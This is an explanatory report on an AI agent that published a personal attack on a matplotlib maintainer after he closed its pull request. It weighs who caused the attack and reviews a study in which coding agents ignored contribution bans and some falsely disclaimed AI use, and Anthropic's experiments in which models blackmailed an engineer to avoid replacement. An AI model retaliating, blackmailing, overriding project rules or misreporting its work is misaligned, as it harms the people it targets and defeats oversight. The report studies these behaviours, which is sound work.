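# AI agents that act against people who refuse them, and who answers when no operator comes forward

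## The matplotlib incident of February 2026

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions such as browsing websites, posting messages, and writing and submitting code. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and can change or stop it. Early in 2026 many people began to run agents on the open internet, often for days at a time and with little supervision. Some of these agents made requests of strangers. In February 2026, after a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh refused one agent's request, the agent published a personal attack on him. For about six days nobody admitted to running the agent, and the person who then got in touch did so anonymously.

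Shambaugh helps run matplotlib, a package of code for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. The project is open source, which means that anyone may read and reuse its code, or propose a change by submitting a pull request. A maintainer, often an unpaid volunteer like Shambaugh, decides whether to accept or close each request. All of this happens in public on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code.

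The record of the incident consists mostly of the agent's posts and comments and four blog posts by Shambaugh (2026), titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is the injured party and writes from that perspective, but he also published the agent's GitHub activity data and quoted the operator at length, so readers can check much of his account.

### How an OpenClaw agent works

The agent went by the name MJ Rathbun, used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, and ran on OpenClaw, an agent framework, which is software that gives a language model memory, tools and a schedule. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 as a personal assistant for jobs such as managing calendars and summarising email, and a post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to it in late January.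 One of its earlier names was Clawdbot, a play on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* recounts that Anthropic asked for a change, and that Steinberger chose Moltbot, because lobsters molt to grow, then OpenClaw a few days later. Agents built on the framework still often have crabs or lobsters in their names and profiles.

OpenClaw works with many models. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page introducing the research group's assistants, lists one that runs on Claude and others that run on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. An operator installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a model, and gives it accounts and tools. The model starts each session with no memory of the last one, so OpenClaw keeps plain-text files that the model reads at the start and can rewrite as it goes. One of these files, SOUL.md, contains the agent's personality and rules. The default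 version includes an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, so the agent's character can change without the operator editing anything.

An OpenClaw agent's schedule matters as much as its memory. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes such an agent as working from standing instructions without being prompted, whereas a chatbot waits for a question. MJ Rathbun's operator later told Shambaugh about having the agent create timed reminders for itself to check GitHub for mentions, look for projects, write changes, open pull requests, and reply to comments. The agent also kept a blog about its work, which the operator could read instead of messages. Everything ran on a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside a computer, with its own accounts to keep the operator's personal data out of reach. The operator also switched between models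 from several providers, so no single company saw everything the agent did.

On the *About MJ Rathbun* page of its website, the agent described itself as a scientific programmer, expert in five programming languages and keen to fix bugs in open-source research software. Elsewhere on the site, it said it was an OpenClaw agent.

### Pull request 31132

By February, coding agents had brought matplotlib a surge of low-quality contributions, each of which a volunteer had to review. The project therefore required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change.

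The task that MJ Rathbun picked up was also reserved for people learning to contribute. Issue 31130 in matplotlib's list of known problems proposed replacing one function for stacking arrays of numbers with a faster equivalent. Shambaugh had found the speed-up himself, and in his second post he explains that he spent longer writing up the issue and running the benchmarks than he would have spent making the change. He did so because the project sets aside some easy tasks, labelled "Good first issue", for newcomers, and maintainers help them through the process. Neither the agent nor the project benefits from that help if the agent will not remember the lesson.

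The agent's contribution was small and looked competent. Its log of the episode, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists three places in the code where it judged the swap safe and records a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request with a short comment, noting that the contributor's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and that the issue was meant for human contributors.

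Accounts of the timing differ. NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* dates the submission to 10 February, while Mossdorf's *WTF*, published by the German technology site heise, dates the closure to Wednesday the 11th. Both can be right if the exchange ran past midnight or the writers used different time zones. The agent's log places the submission, the closure and the attack within two hours, and the blogger DeepakNess counts about 30 minutes from the closure to the agent's next comment. If both figures are right, the request was open for at most an hour and a half. Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* says Shambaugh closed it "on sight", but Ars Technica, the technology news site that published the article, later withdrew it for reasons given below.

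### The attack post

The agent then retaliated against Shambaugh. Retaliation here means action directed at a person after that person refused the agent, and it implies no feeling or motive in the software. The log lists the steps, and some of the commands, in order. Under the heading "Research the target", it shows that the agent queried GitHub for Shambaugh's profile and past contributions to matplotlib. The agent found at least seven accepted pull requests that made the code faster. It then wrote a post of roughly 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story" and published it on its website. Finally, it commented on the closed pull request, addressing Shambaugh by username and linking to the post. The first link did not work, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again. Willison's blog note *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces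 the comment, which ended: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

The post accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy because he had closed a change that promised a 36% speedup, after having his own change accepted for making some code 25% faster. The post was right that he did the same kind of work, that nobody had reviewed the agent's code on its technical merits, and that he closed the change because of who had submitted it. But the two percentages came from different changes and have no bearing on whether a beginners' task should go to an agent. Shambaugh said the post ignored the context that explained his decision.

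The post then turned to his state of mind, portraying him as a man who saw an AI submit a good optimisation, felt threatened, and wondered what he was still worth. "It's insecurity, plain and simple", the agent wrote, and it accused him of protecting "his little fiefdom". It called the closure discrimination and urged readers to reject gatekeepers like him. Its only evidence for any of this was a two-sentence comment and a list of code contributions. It had also searched the internet for personal information about him, which it used to argue that he was "better than this". Shambaugh adds that the post contained hallucinated details, which are falsehoods that a language model produces as fluently as facts. He does not say which details these were, so that charge rests on his word, but the guesses about his motives appear in the passages he quotes.

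The log ended with lessons, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The next steps it listed included watching whether Shambaugh responded, perhaps appealing to the other maintainers, and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights".

Many readers asked why Shambaugh had not accepted the code if it was good. After further discussion, the maintainers concluded that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to merge, whoever had submitted it. One commenter under Shambaugh's second post objected that a human newcomer would also have resented the wasted effort, and that a rejection on technical grounds would have avoided the quarrel. The objection has some merit as advice, but it is weaker as a criticism of the original decision, because the maintainers reached their technical verdict only after the request had closed.

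### Apology, appeal and shutdown

Shambaugh answered the agent in the pull request. He explained why the issue was reserved, called the post a wholly inappropriate response, and wrote that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed. He also wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct in the project. He meant the reply mainly for future agents that might read the page. The maintainers later locked the thread.

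The agent then posted an apology on its blog, titled *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*. The post's URL gives the date as 11 February, and the text survives in a copy on Longterm Wiki. The agent called its earlier response "personal and unfair", accepted that maintainers set limits for good reasons, and promised to read a project's policies before contributing. It left the attack online, and over the following days it kept opening pull requests in other open-source projects and blogging about them.

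In his first post, which was circulating by 12 February, Shambaugh appealed to whoever had deployed the agent. He wrote that he was not upset, that the person could stay anonymous, and that he wanted to know which model the agent ran on and what its SOUL.md contained. He suggested that anyone unsure whether the agent was theirs should check. Some people might really not have known, because they were starting OpenClaw agents and coming back a week later to see what had happened. He wrote that the deployer was responsible in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer the agent was running on. A few days later he renewed the appeal and asked any claimant to prove it by sending him a unique key and posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

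Around 17 February, six days after the attack, the operator wrote to Shambaugh. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it was published. The operator did not explain why the agent was left running for those six days. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and the GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to leave the account in place to preserve the public record.

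### Reception

Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally in places where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog. Readers who began with his own account or the full GitHub discussion tended to side with him. This is his impression of the comments that reached him, with no sample or count behind it, but the pattern is plausible. He doesn't think the agent's supporters were foolish. The post was well made and emotionally effective, and checking every claim in it would have taken far longer than reading it.

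On Friday 13 February, a second set of AI-written falsehoods appeared in the Ars Technica article by Edwards and Orland, which quoted Shambaugh several times. No one from Ars Technica had contacted him, and he had never written some of the sentences the article attributed to his blog. He guesses that someone asked a chatbot to fetch quotations, and that it made up plausible ones because it could not open his blog, which blocks AI tools. One invented quotation had him warning that inaccurate AI-written claims can become part of a lasting public record.

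Ars Technica pulled the story. Its *Editor's Note* (2026), dated 15 February, admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations, called this "a serious failure of our standards" and said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, apologised and took responsibility. Ars Technica later dismissed him, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* first reported. Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state exactly what had been wrong with it, because some readers took the retraction to mean that the agent's attack had never happened.

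In his third post, Shambaugh compares the two episodes, and the comparison is central to the dispute about responsibility. Ars Technica had a reputation to protect, and it corrected the record within days. More than 1,300 people commented on its statement, and they knew whom to be angry with. The agent had no reputation to lose, and in the days when a correction would have helped most, there was no known operator to ask for one.

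Shambaugh also worries about AI systems reading the post, which earlier victims of online attacks did not have to consider. A person who finds it under his name will probably be puzzled and look further, but an employer's AI system might find it while screening a job application and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. When he tried several chatbots on his own case, they often cut the conversation off, which he attributed to their safety filters. Two commenters suggested instead that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. His trials are therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would treat the accusations in an ordinary search.

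He called himself "a uniquely well-prepared first target". He knew before the attack appeared that its author was an AI agent, so he had no reason to fear that an obsessive stranger might come looking for him. He had experimented with coding agents on his own machine and had followed OpenClaw's spread. He had long been careful about what he posted under his real name, had removed his details from data brokers, and had frozen his credit reports to make it harder to borrow in his name. He also had hours free that same day to draft a public reply. Even so, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* says that going public came at "tremendous cost to his privacy".

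"The next thousand people won't be ready", he writes. Most people have left more of themselves online than he has, under usernames that an agent could connect, and some have secrets they would pay to keep. A false accusation might work nearly as well as a true one, particularly if it reached the victim's family with a convincing fake picture. This forecast rests on one case, in which the attack failed. Matplotlib did not take the code, and his account of events spread widely. But he was protected mostly by knowledge and preparation that few other targets would have, and the attack required almost nothing from the agent's operator.

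Shambaugh knew of no earlier case of its kind outside a laboratory. Willison recalled a milder one from December 2025, when agents from AI Village, a public experiment, sent well-known open-source programmers unwanted "acts of kindness". Those agents wasted people's time but did not try to shame anyone into accepting their code.

The incident led to two disputes, one of them about why the agent published the post. Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might produce unprompted, but added that an operator could just as easily have asked for it while staying in full control. The answer depends on how much one trusts an anonymous operator's account, and on what one infers from the agent's instructions and activity about who was directing it.

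The other dispute is over who should answer for it. In his reply in the pull request, Shambaugh said that responsibility lay with whoever had deployed the agent. The operator has since given an explanation of sorts, but nobody can identify them, so nobody can impose a penalty. Several other parties contributed to what happened: the companies that trained the models, the developers who gave away a framework that lets an agent rewrite its own rules, and the website that carried the post. Informed people disagree about whether any of them shares the blame, or whether nobody is to blame for an act that perhaps nobody intended.

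## Three explanations of why the agent attacked the maintainer

People who have followed the matplotlib episode explain the attack post in three ways. Some think a person wrote it or told the agent to write it. Others blame SOUL.md, the agent's personality file, because it described a character who might well write such a post. A third group points to the agent's task, which was to get code accepted. They think that when Shambaugh's refusal blocked this, the agent produced the kind of angry public post that people have long written about each other. The personality file and the blocked task could both have contributed. The first explanation is an alternative to these two, and it is the hardest to test because most of the information about the agent's instructions comes from the person under suspicion.

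### The operator's account

The operator published a statement on the agent's blog, and Shambaugh quotes it at length. The operator describes a broad job of finding and fixing bugs in science-related open-source projects and opening pull requests. The agent also had to blog about its dealings on GitHub.

By this account, the operator supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words, such as "what code did you fix?" and "any blog updates?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reviewing the post before it went up. One clause of the denial lacks a "not" and literally means the opposite, but it comes between two other denials and is almost certainly a typo. The operator says that when the agent passed on the complaints about its post, the entire reply was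 "you should act more professional".

If this is true, the agent needed no special prompting to write about the closed pull request, because writing about its GitHub interactions was already part of its job. That still doesn't explain why the write-up became a personal attack. The operator also routinely told the agent to respond without asking, so there was no step at which a person might have seen a draft.

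Very little of this can be checked. The operator is anonymous, and nobody else has seen the messages. When closing the account, the operator announced that the agent's virtual machine would be permanently deleted, along with any record of what the model had received. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats the operator's statement that the agent rotated among several companies' models, so the post could have come from any of them. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page lists the underlying model as unidentified.

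### What the activity log can establish

The GitHub record can be checked without relying on the operator's word. After Shambaugh publicly asked for help analysing the agent's behaviour, Robert Lehmann sent him a spreadsheet that showed how to extract an account's activity, and Shambaugh used the method to collect a fuller set of data. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours without a real break, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack post appeared eight hours into that period, which also includes the original pull request and the later apology.

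The account was active at a steady pace through three nights, so software was probably running it for most of that time. A team working in shifts could have done the same, but that would be a lot of effort for a prank. The speed is also evidence of software, because the agent researched Shambaugh and published posts of around a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand.

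None of this shows whose idea the attack was, because an operator's messages to an agent do not appear on GitHub. If, in the eighth hour or before the session began, the operator had typed a one-line order to go after Shambaugh, the agent would have researched, written and posted the attack at its usual speed, and the public log would look the same. The log is therefore strong evidence that an agent ran the account rather than a human doing all the typing, but it is almost no evidence about whether a human ordered the attack.

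Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have hinted at when the operator was awake. He thought the result mostly reflected the habits of users in the United States, because much of the activity was replies to other people.

### The case for a human hand

Sceptics have several reasons to doubt that the agent acted on its own. The operator could message the agent at any point in the 59 hours and could post to its blog, as the later statement proved. The operator kept quiet for six days while the story spread, then came forward anonymously, with an apology that began with "if". The published SOUL.md could be fabricated. In a comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), a note on the case by the security writer Bruce Schneier, a reader named Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. The operator also has an obvious interest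 in people believing that the agent misbehaved by itself.

People also pose as agents fairly often. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. It is unclear whether those people typed the posts themselves or told an agent what to post.

A commenter under Shambaugh's fourth post offers the most detailed version of the suspicion. The commenter thought the attack differed too much in tone and concerns from the rest of the agent's blog, and suspected that the operator was role-playing. On this account, the operator had created a character, identified with it, and took it badly when Shambaugh turned it away for being an AI agent. The commenter also doubted that Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, could have written the attack unaided, but this carries little weight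 because nobody knows which model wrote it. The point about tone is stronger, and a careful comparison with the agent's other posts could test it.

The case is weaker on motive. A troll would probably have attacked someone else too, but Shambaugh knows of no other attack by this agent, which apologised instead. Someone seeking attention had little reason to expect a quarrel over a small speed-up in a charting library to spread so widely. Money was a possible motive, since somebody created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN, but they did so an hour or two after the story took off on Hacker News. That timing fits opportunists who had read the news, and Shambaugh also thinks opportunists are more likely to have created it.

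The agent's posts have the usual marks of machine writing, such as heavy bolding, short lead-in questions and a constantly earnest tone, while the operator's statement wanders and contains spelling mistakes. The statement also uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences make it unlikely that the operator personally wrote the attack, but they don't rule out that the operator told the agent to write it.

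Shambaugh puts the chance that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. He gives 20% to an operator who directed the attack or saw it coming and approved it, and 75% to an agent that acted without instruction, review or approval. These figures are his informed judgement rather than calculations. The activity log seems to support the 5% well. The split between 75% and 20% depends much more on the operator's word and the absence of a convincing motive, so a reader who distrusts anonymous statements could reasonably narrow the gap.

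### Reading the personality file

The SOUL.md that the operator released is about a page long. OpenClaw's default version opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." The operator's version opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" A list of "Core Truths" follows, with instructions to hold strong opinions, swear when it suits the moment, and support free speech. The item most relevant to a rejected pull request is "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" It also forbids letting humans or AI "bully or intimidate you".

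The agent was right about speed, the only measure it had applied. The file has no guidance for an agent that is right about the code but wrong to submit it. It does provide a way to describe opposition, as bullying that calls for pushback, and the post described the closure in much the same terms.

Other lines in the file are at odds with the attack. "Don't be an asshole" and a ban on leaking private material appear under the heading "The Only Real Rule", and "Charm over cruelty" appears elsewhere. Brevity is mandatory, yet the attack ran to 1,100 words. The agent was also supposed to read the documentation before asking for help, but it evidently had not absorbed matplotlib's rules on AI contributions, since it promised in its apology to read such policies in future. The line that seems closest to encouraging the attack, "Call things out", is followed by a sentence about warning someone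 who is about to do something dumb. It permits the agent to be frank with the person it works for, and covers publicly denouncing a stranger only on a loose reading.

So the file did not call for the post and, on a fair reading, prohibited it. But the prohibition is one vague sentence, followed immediately by "Everything else is fair game", while the file encourages the agent throughout to be important, opinionated and unyielding. People who believe they are exposing discrimination rarely think they are being assholes, and a model writing in the voice of such a person can easily overlook the rule.

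The file contains no jailbreak, meaning a prompt built to get a model past its safety training, typically with layers of role-play, fake system instructions or strings of odd characters. A filter that looks for jailbreaks would not have flagged it. Shambaugh found the lack of a jailbreak the most remarkable thing about the file. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who was suspicious of the lines about being a god and about free speech but still called it "a very tame configuration".

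Before the file came out, Shambaugh had guessed that even a tamer one would be enough to prompt the attack. He imagined an operator adding a line about a "scientific coding specialist" to OpenClaw's default text, which already encourages the agent to be helpful, have opinions and be resourceful. An agent with that file might treat a rejection as an attack on its identity. The real file was more combative than his guess, so the added lines matter, and it would help to know where they came from.

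The evidence about who wrote the file is mixed. "Your a scientific programming God" and the misspelt "1st ammendment" look like a person's typing, while many other lines read like a model's prose. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the free-speech line were added, and mentions that the agent spent time early on at Moltbook, where it might have picked up such language and written it into its own instructions. But the file includes an instruction to tell the user about any change. Either the agent didn't do so, the operator didn't pay attention, or the operator wrote the lines and doesn't want to admit it.

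The punctuation is weak evidence that a human typed or pasted the "Don't stand down" item. In the copy that Shambaugh published, it is the only item with curly apostrophes, which he had noticed in the operator's statement but not in the agent's posts. However, programs sometimes change apostrophes when people copy text between them. The agent also published most of the same file in a farewell post, *My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out*. The match between the two copies is only limited evidence that the file is genuine, because the operator could post to the same blog.

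If the file caused the attack, the same agent should have been quarrelsome in other disputes and milder with a different file. Its later behavior can't be used to test this. As far as Shambaugh knows, it kept submitting code elsewhere without attacking anyone, but by then it had published an apology and, if the operator is truthful, received the message about acting more professionally.

### The refusal as an obstacle

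*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a catalogue of incidents drawn from public reports, describes the post as "an escalatory, manipulative response to achieve its goal of code acceptance" and leaves the agent's personality aside. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) offer a theory for such cases that does not require a motive. They borrow it from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people under strong pressure to reach a goal, but without legitimate means to do so, tend to substitute means of their own. An agent whose job is to get code changes merged is in a structurally similar position when its pull request is closed.

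Some of the agent's behaviour fits this explanation. It linked to the post from the closed pull request and planned a possible appeal to the other maintainers, both sensible ways to get a decision reversed. Its plan to build a case for "AI contributor rights" fits less well, because that would not have helped get this particular change accepted.

The pressure probably took the form of a character attack because of the text on which companies train language models. The goal alone doesn't explain that form. The online call-out is a common genre, in which the writer searches someone's record for an inconsistency, guesses at a shameful motive and appeals to the crowd. The attack on Shambaugh does all three. The passage that Cyber Magazine's *MJ Rathbun* (2026) reprints narrates his private thoughts as though the writer had access to them. This is standard in call-outs, though nothing in SOUL.md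 called for it. One of Shambaugh's commenters similarly argued that the program has no feelings to hurt and responds the way it has seen people respond on the internet.

If a blocked goal and familiar examples of outrage to copy were enough, agents with bland personality files should retaliate too, and maintainers should see it often. There is some evidence that coding agents persist when told no. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) reports tests in which they went ahead with banned work even after receiving the exact rule against it. But persisting with code is very different from attacking a person. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined contributions that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output and found that only 4.1% of the contributors protested, including those who merely questioned the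 decision or asked for the request to be reopened. Not all of these contributors were autonomous agents, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how often an agent would react. Still, if refusals rarely produce even a complaint, something else probably helped to turn this one into an attack, and the personality file is the obvious candidate.

The agent's log of the episode lists "Fight back" among the lessons. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat such text as a system's account of itself, not as a report of its motive, because a model's stated reasoning can differ from whatever produced its behaviour. In a later comment, the agent wrote that its operator had told it not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers, and that this guidance came only after the matplotlib incident, which would support the operator's version. But in the same comment the agent appeared to claim that it had deployed itself.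 Shambaugh thought the comment confused and advised against relying on it.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much the case establishes. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) describe the agent as having written the attack autonomously, but conclude that neither the operator nor any observer could determine why, and that nobody can now reconstruct the chain of causes. Lemieux and Abouzeid separately rate how sure one can be that an autonomous agent performed an action and of the reason for it. They score this case low on both, and it is the only entry in their table with a low score for who acted. Both papers rely on Shambaugh for the facts and add no new evidence, so their disagreement is about interpretation. The low score for who acted seems too harsh if it means doubt that software was running the account, but about right if it means doubt about who initiated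 the attack.

### What a rerun would show

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. A researcher would give an agent the published SOUL.md, the same job and blogging instructions, and a copy of the matplotlib issue, then close its pull request with Shambaugh's comment. The researcher would run this a few hundred times and count how often the agent attacked him, then repeat the test with OpenClaw's default file, with the "Don't stand down" item removed, and with several different models. If attacks were common with the published file and rare with the default one, the file would be the main cause. Similar rates under every file would point to the model and the blocked task. Further runs with a one-line order to retaliate would show how readily each model obeys such an order.

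No published study appears to have done this. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe a comparable effort at Anthropic, which reran incidents where its Claude models had reached real computer systems during security exercises. Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of the repeats and newer models in about 30%. In follow-up experiments, adding signs that an attack was unauthorised sharply lowered the rate for Claude Opus 4.7. A single incident could not have revealed either difference. But Anthropic had the models and the transcripts, while anyone rerunning the matplotlib case would have to guess which model was used and would lack the agent's accumulated notes. Newer models' training data may also include accounts of the incident, which could change how they respond to a copy of it.

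If a rerun of 300 trials produced no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). If agents like this one met with 10,000 refusals across the internet, a 1% rate would mean a hundred attacks, and a rate of one in 10,000 would be enough to produce the single case that became famous. A rerun could therefore show that unprompted attacks happen easily, but it would have to be very large to show that they don't happen. Even then, it couldn't establish what this operator typed that week.

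### Whether the answer matters

Shambaugh argues that whether someone told the agent to retaliate matters less than people think, because neither answer is reassuring. He had earlier called this a "distinction with little difference". If someone did tell it to, targeted harassment has become easy and untraceable, and if nobody did, software attacked a person who stood in its way.

For the target, Shambaugh is largely right, because the same accusations appear under the target's name in search results whoever had the idea. He adds that if an agent can drift into such behaviour by accident, someone could easily cause it on purpose. That inference is sound, but causing it on purpose doesn't show that it can happen by accident. If a person ordered the attack, the case shows that an agent will follow a nasty instruction and reveals almost nothing about what agents do when left alone. Anyone who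 cites it as evidence of AI systems acting against human wishes therefore needs to know whether a person ordered the attack, even though Shambaugh is willing to leave that question open.

Blame depends even more on which explanation is true. An operator who ordered the post used the agent to attack a man and then lied about it. One who wrote "Don't stand down" into the file and stopped paying attention was careless about a danger that was fairly easy to see. If the agent added the line itself after reading other bots' posts, the operator was at fault for leaving the agent unsupervised and for letting it run for days after the complaints arrived.

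## How agents respond to refusal in experiments and in use

### How a refusal enters the loop

An agent framework sends the model one long text containing its instructions, its task and a record of what it has done so far. The model outputs its next action, such as a command to run or a comment to post. The framework carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and sends the updated text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model marks the job as finished, stops for a person's input, or reaches a limit on time or steps.

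An agent receives a refusal as text, in the same place it would otherwise find the output of a failed test. This is true of both Shambaugh's comment on the closed pull request and an error message reading "permission denied". Developers want a coding agent to respond to a failed test by trying something else, and much of its usefulness comes from doing so. After a refusal, the instruction to get code accepted is still there when the model picks its next action, so the refusal ends the job only if the model treats it as final.

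An agent can respond to a refusal in four ways. It can stop and report that the job is unfinished. It can ask its operator or the person who refused what to do. It can work around the restriction, for example by finding another command that does what the blocked one would have done. Or it can act against the person who refused, by attacking, threatening or deceiving them.

Training that rewards only completion tends to discourage stopping. Suppose a developer gives a model one point for finishing a task and zero for stopping. A workaround that succeeds one time in five earns 0.2 points on average, so training will favour it even though it usually fails. If the workaround breaks a rule and the grader notices half of such violations, the penalty has to exceed 0.4 points before stopping becomes the better choice. Real training is more complicated, so this calculation is a reason to expect persistence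 but not evidence that it happens. It also explains workarounds better than it explains retaliation, because insulting a maintainer is unlikely to get code merged.

Instructions can also make an agent less likely to consult a human or stop. If the operator's account is accurate, MJ Rathbun had orders to respond without asking, which discouraged it from consulting a human, and its personality file included the line "Don't stand down," which discouraged it from stopping.

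### Coding agents and contribution rules

*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, a July 2026 study by three researchers at Peking University, tested whether agents stop when a project does not want their work. The researchers collected 455 rules on AI from 102 open-source communities and kept four types: bans on AI contributions, requirements to disclose AI use, requirements to run certain checks, and rules that reserve a step, such as opening the pull request, for a human. They then picked 106 real, fairly simple bugs from 49 projects with such rules.

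The researchers gave the bugs to four agents: OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent worked in a private copy of the project with the real fix removed. It produced code changes and wrote a pull request, which stood in for a submission and was not sent to any maintainer.

In the unaided runs, the researchers left the rules where the project kept them. In other runs, they used a file that the agent loads automatically to give it either a one-sentence reminder that the project had an AI policy or the exact text of the rule. When an unaided run broke a rule, the researchers sent the agent one message naming the rule and gave it one chance to correct the violation. Each agent completed 280 runs before this correction step. The table gives the percentage of runs that complied.

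| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI contributions | Unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Rule quoted | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | After correction | 13 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Disclose AI use | Unaided | 23 | 17 | 40 | 37 |
| | Rule quoted | 20 | 60 | 76 | 77 |
| | After correction | 81 | 55 | 96 | 97 |
| Run required checks | Unaided | 54 | 4 | 92 | 42 |
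| | Rule quoted | 46 | 8 | 92 | 42 |
| | After correction | 97 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Leave a step to a human | Unaided | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | After correction | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents almost never looked for the rules, opening the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs. Of the 248 violations in those runs, 242 were by agents that never opened the file. Ignorance seems to be much of the problem with disclosure and checks, because a single correction usually fixed it. Some disclosures were false, however. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been involved.

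Ignorance explains much less of how agents responded to the bans. Agents that could see the ban still did the work, and most kept it after the correction. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 corrected runs, while GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew its contribution in two, DeepSeek in four and Sonnet in seven. According to the abstract, agents never refused under any condition, which slightly overstates the result. The researchers conclude that agents follow instructions that extend their work but resist instructions that undo it. They suggest that training may never have rewarded a model for deciding that it should not contribute, which is the imbalance in the one-point example above.

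There is a more innocent explanation for some of these results. The user had asked the agent to fix a bug, and the ban came from a file in the project. A model that puts its user's request first is doing roughly what developers usually want. This explains the runs with a quoted rule better than the corrected runs, where the complaint arrived as a direct message. But the paper describes that message in one place as asking the agent to fix its submission and in another as asking it to withdraw, and an agent could easily take "fix" to mean more work on the code.

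The researchers also argue that stronger models are less likely to withdraw finished work. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of the four and the only one that never did so. However, the cleanest comparison is with GPT-5.3-Codex, which used the same framework, and the difference between them is two runs in 30, which could easily be chance. It is more certain that a model that fixes more bugs will also have more unwanted fixes to submit. GPT-5.3-Codex produced no contribution in 19 runs on projects with bans, in every case because it had failed to fix the bug or abandoned it.

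The numbers for human-only steps are very rough because they come from nine or ten runs per agent. The study also ends when the agent delivers its work, so it cannot show how an agent reacts when a maintainer closes the request. The tests included no person for an agent to act against.

### The blackmail experiments of 2025

Anthropic's earlier experiments on "agentic misalignment" did include such a person. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It could threaten to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Anthropic tested 16 models. According to the passage Willison quotes, models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks to competitors or similar acts when they had no other way to avoid being replaced or reach their goal.

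Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a deliberately extreme version of the experiment, the models could kill a company executive by cancelling an emergency alert.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. *Scheming in the wild* describes several versions of this objection. The settings were too simple to resemble real workplaces, and their design could itself push a model towards unethical behaviour. The model might have been playing the evil AI from a familiar kind of story. The tests might also show only what a model can do, when it is more useful to know what it tends to do. If a scenario makes stopping and asking useless, the model can only blackmail or fail, so a rate of 96% describes models with no other way to succeed and cannot be carried over to agents doing ordinary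 work.

One reply to the role-playing argument, made by The Next Web (2026), is that the motive makes no difference to the victim. That is right about the harm, but it doesn't show how often such a situation would arise. The other reply is to find real cases. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* describes an earlier belief that nobody had yet seen this kind of behaviour outside research. The matplotlib attack then provided an example. If the agent acted without instruction, its case is in one respect stronger evidence than the experiments, because nobody had cornered it and it could have moved on to another bug. But the experimenters knew exactly what they had told their models, which makes the matplotlib case much weaker in another respect.

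The Next Web reports that newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in these tests, and that every model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. Their training included stories in which fictional AIs face similar dilemmas, choose differently and explain why.

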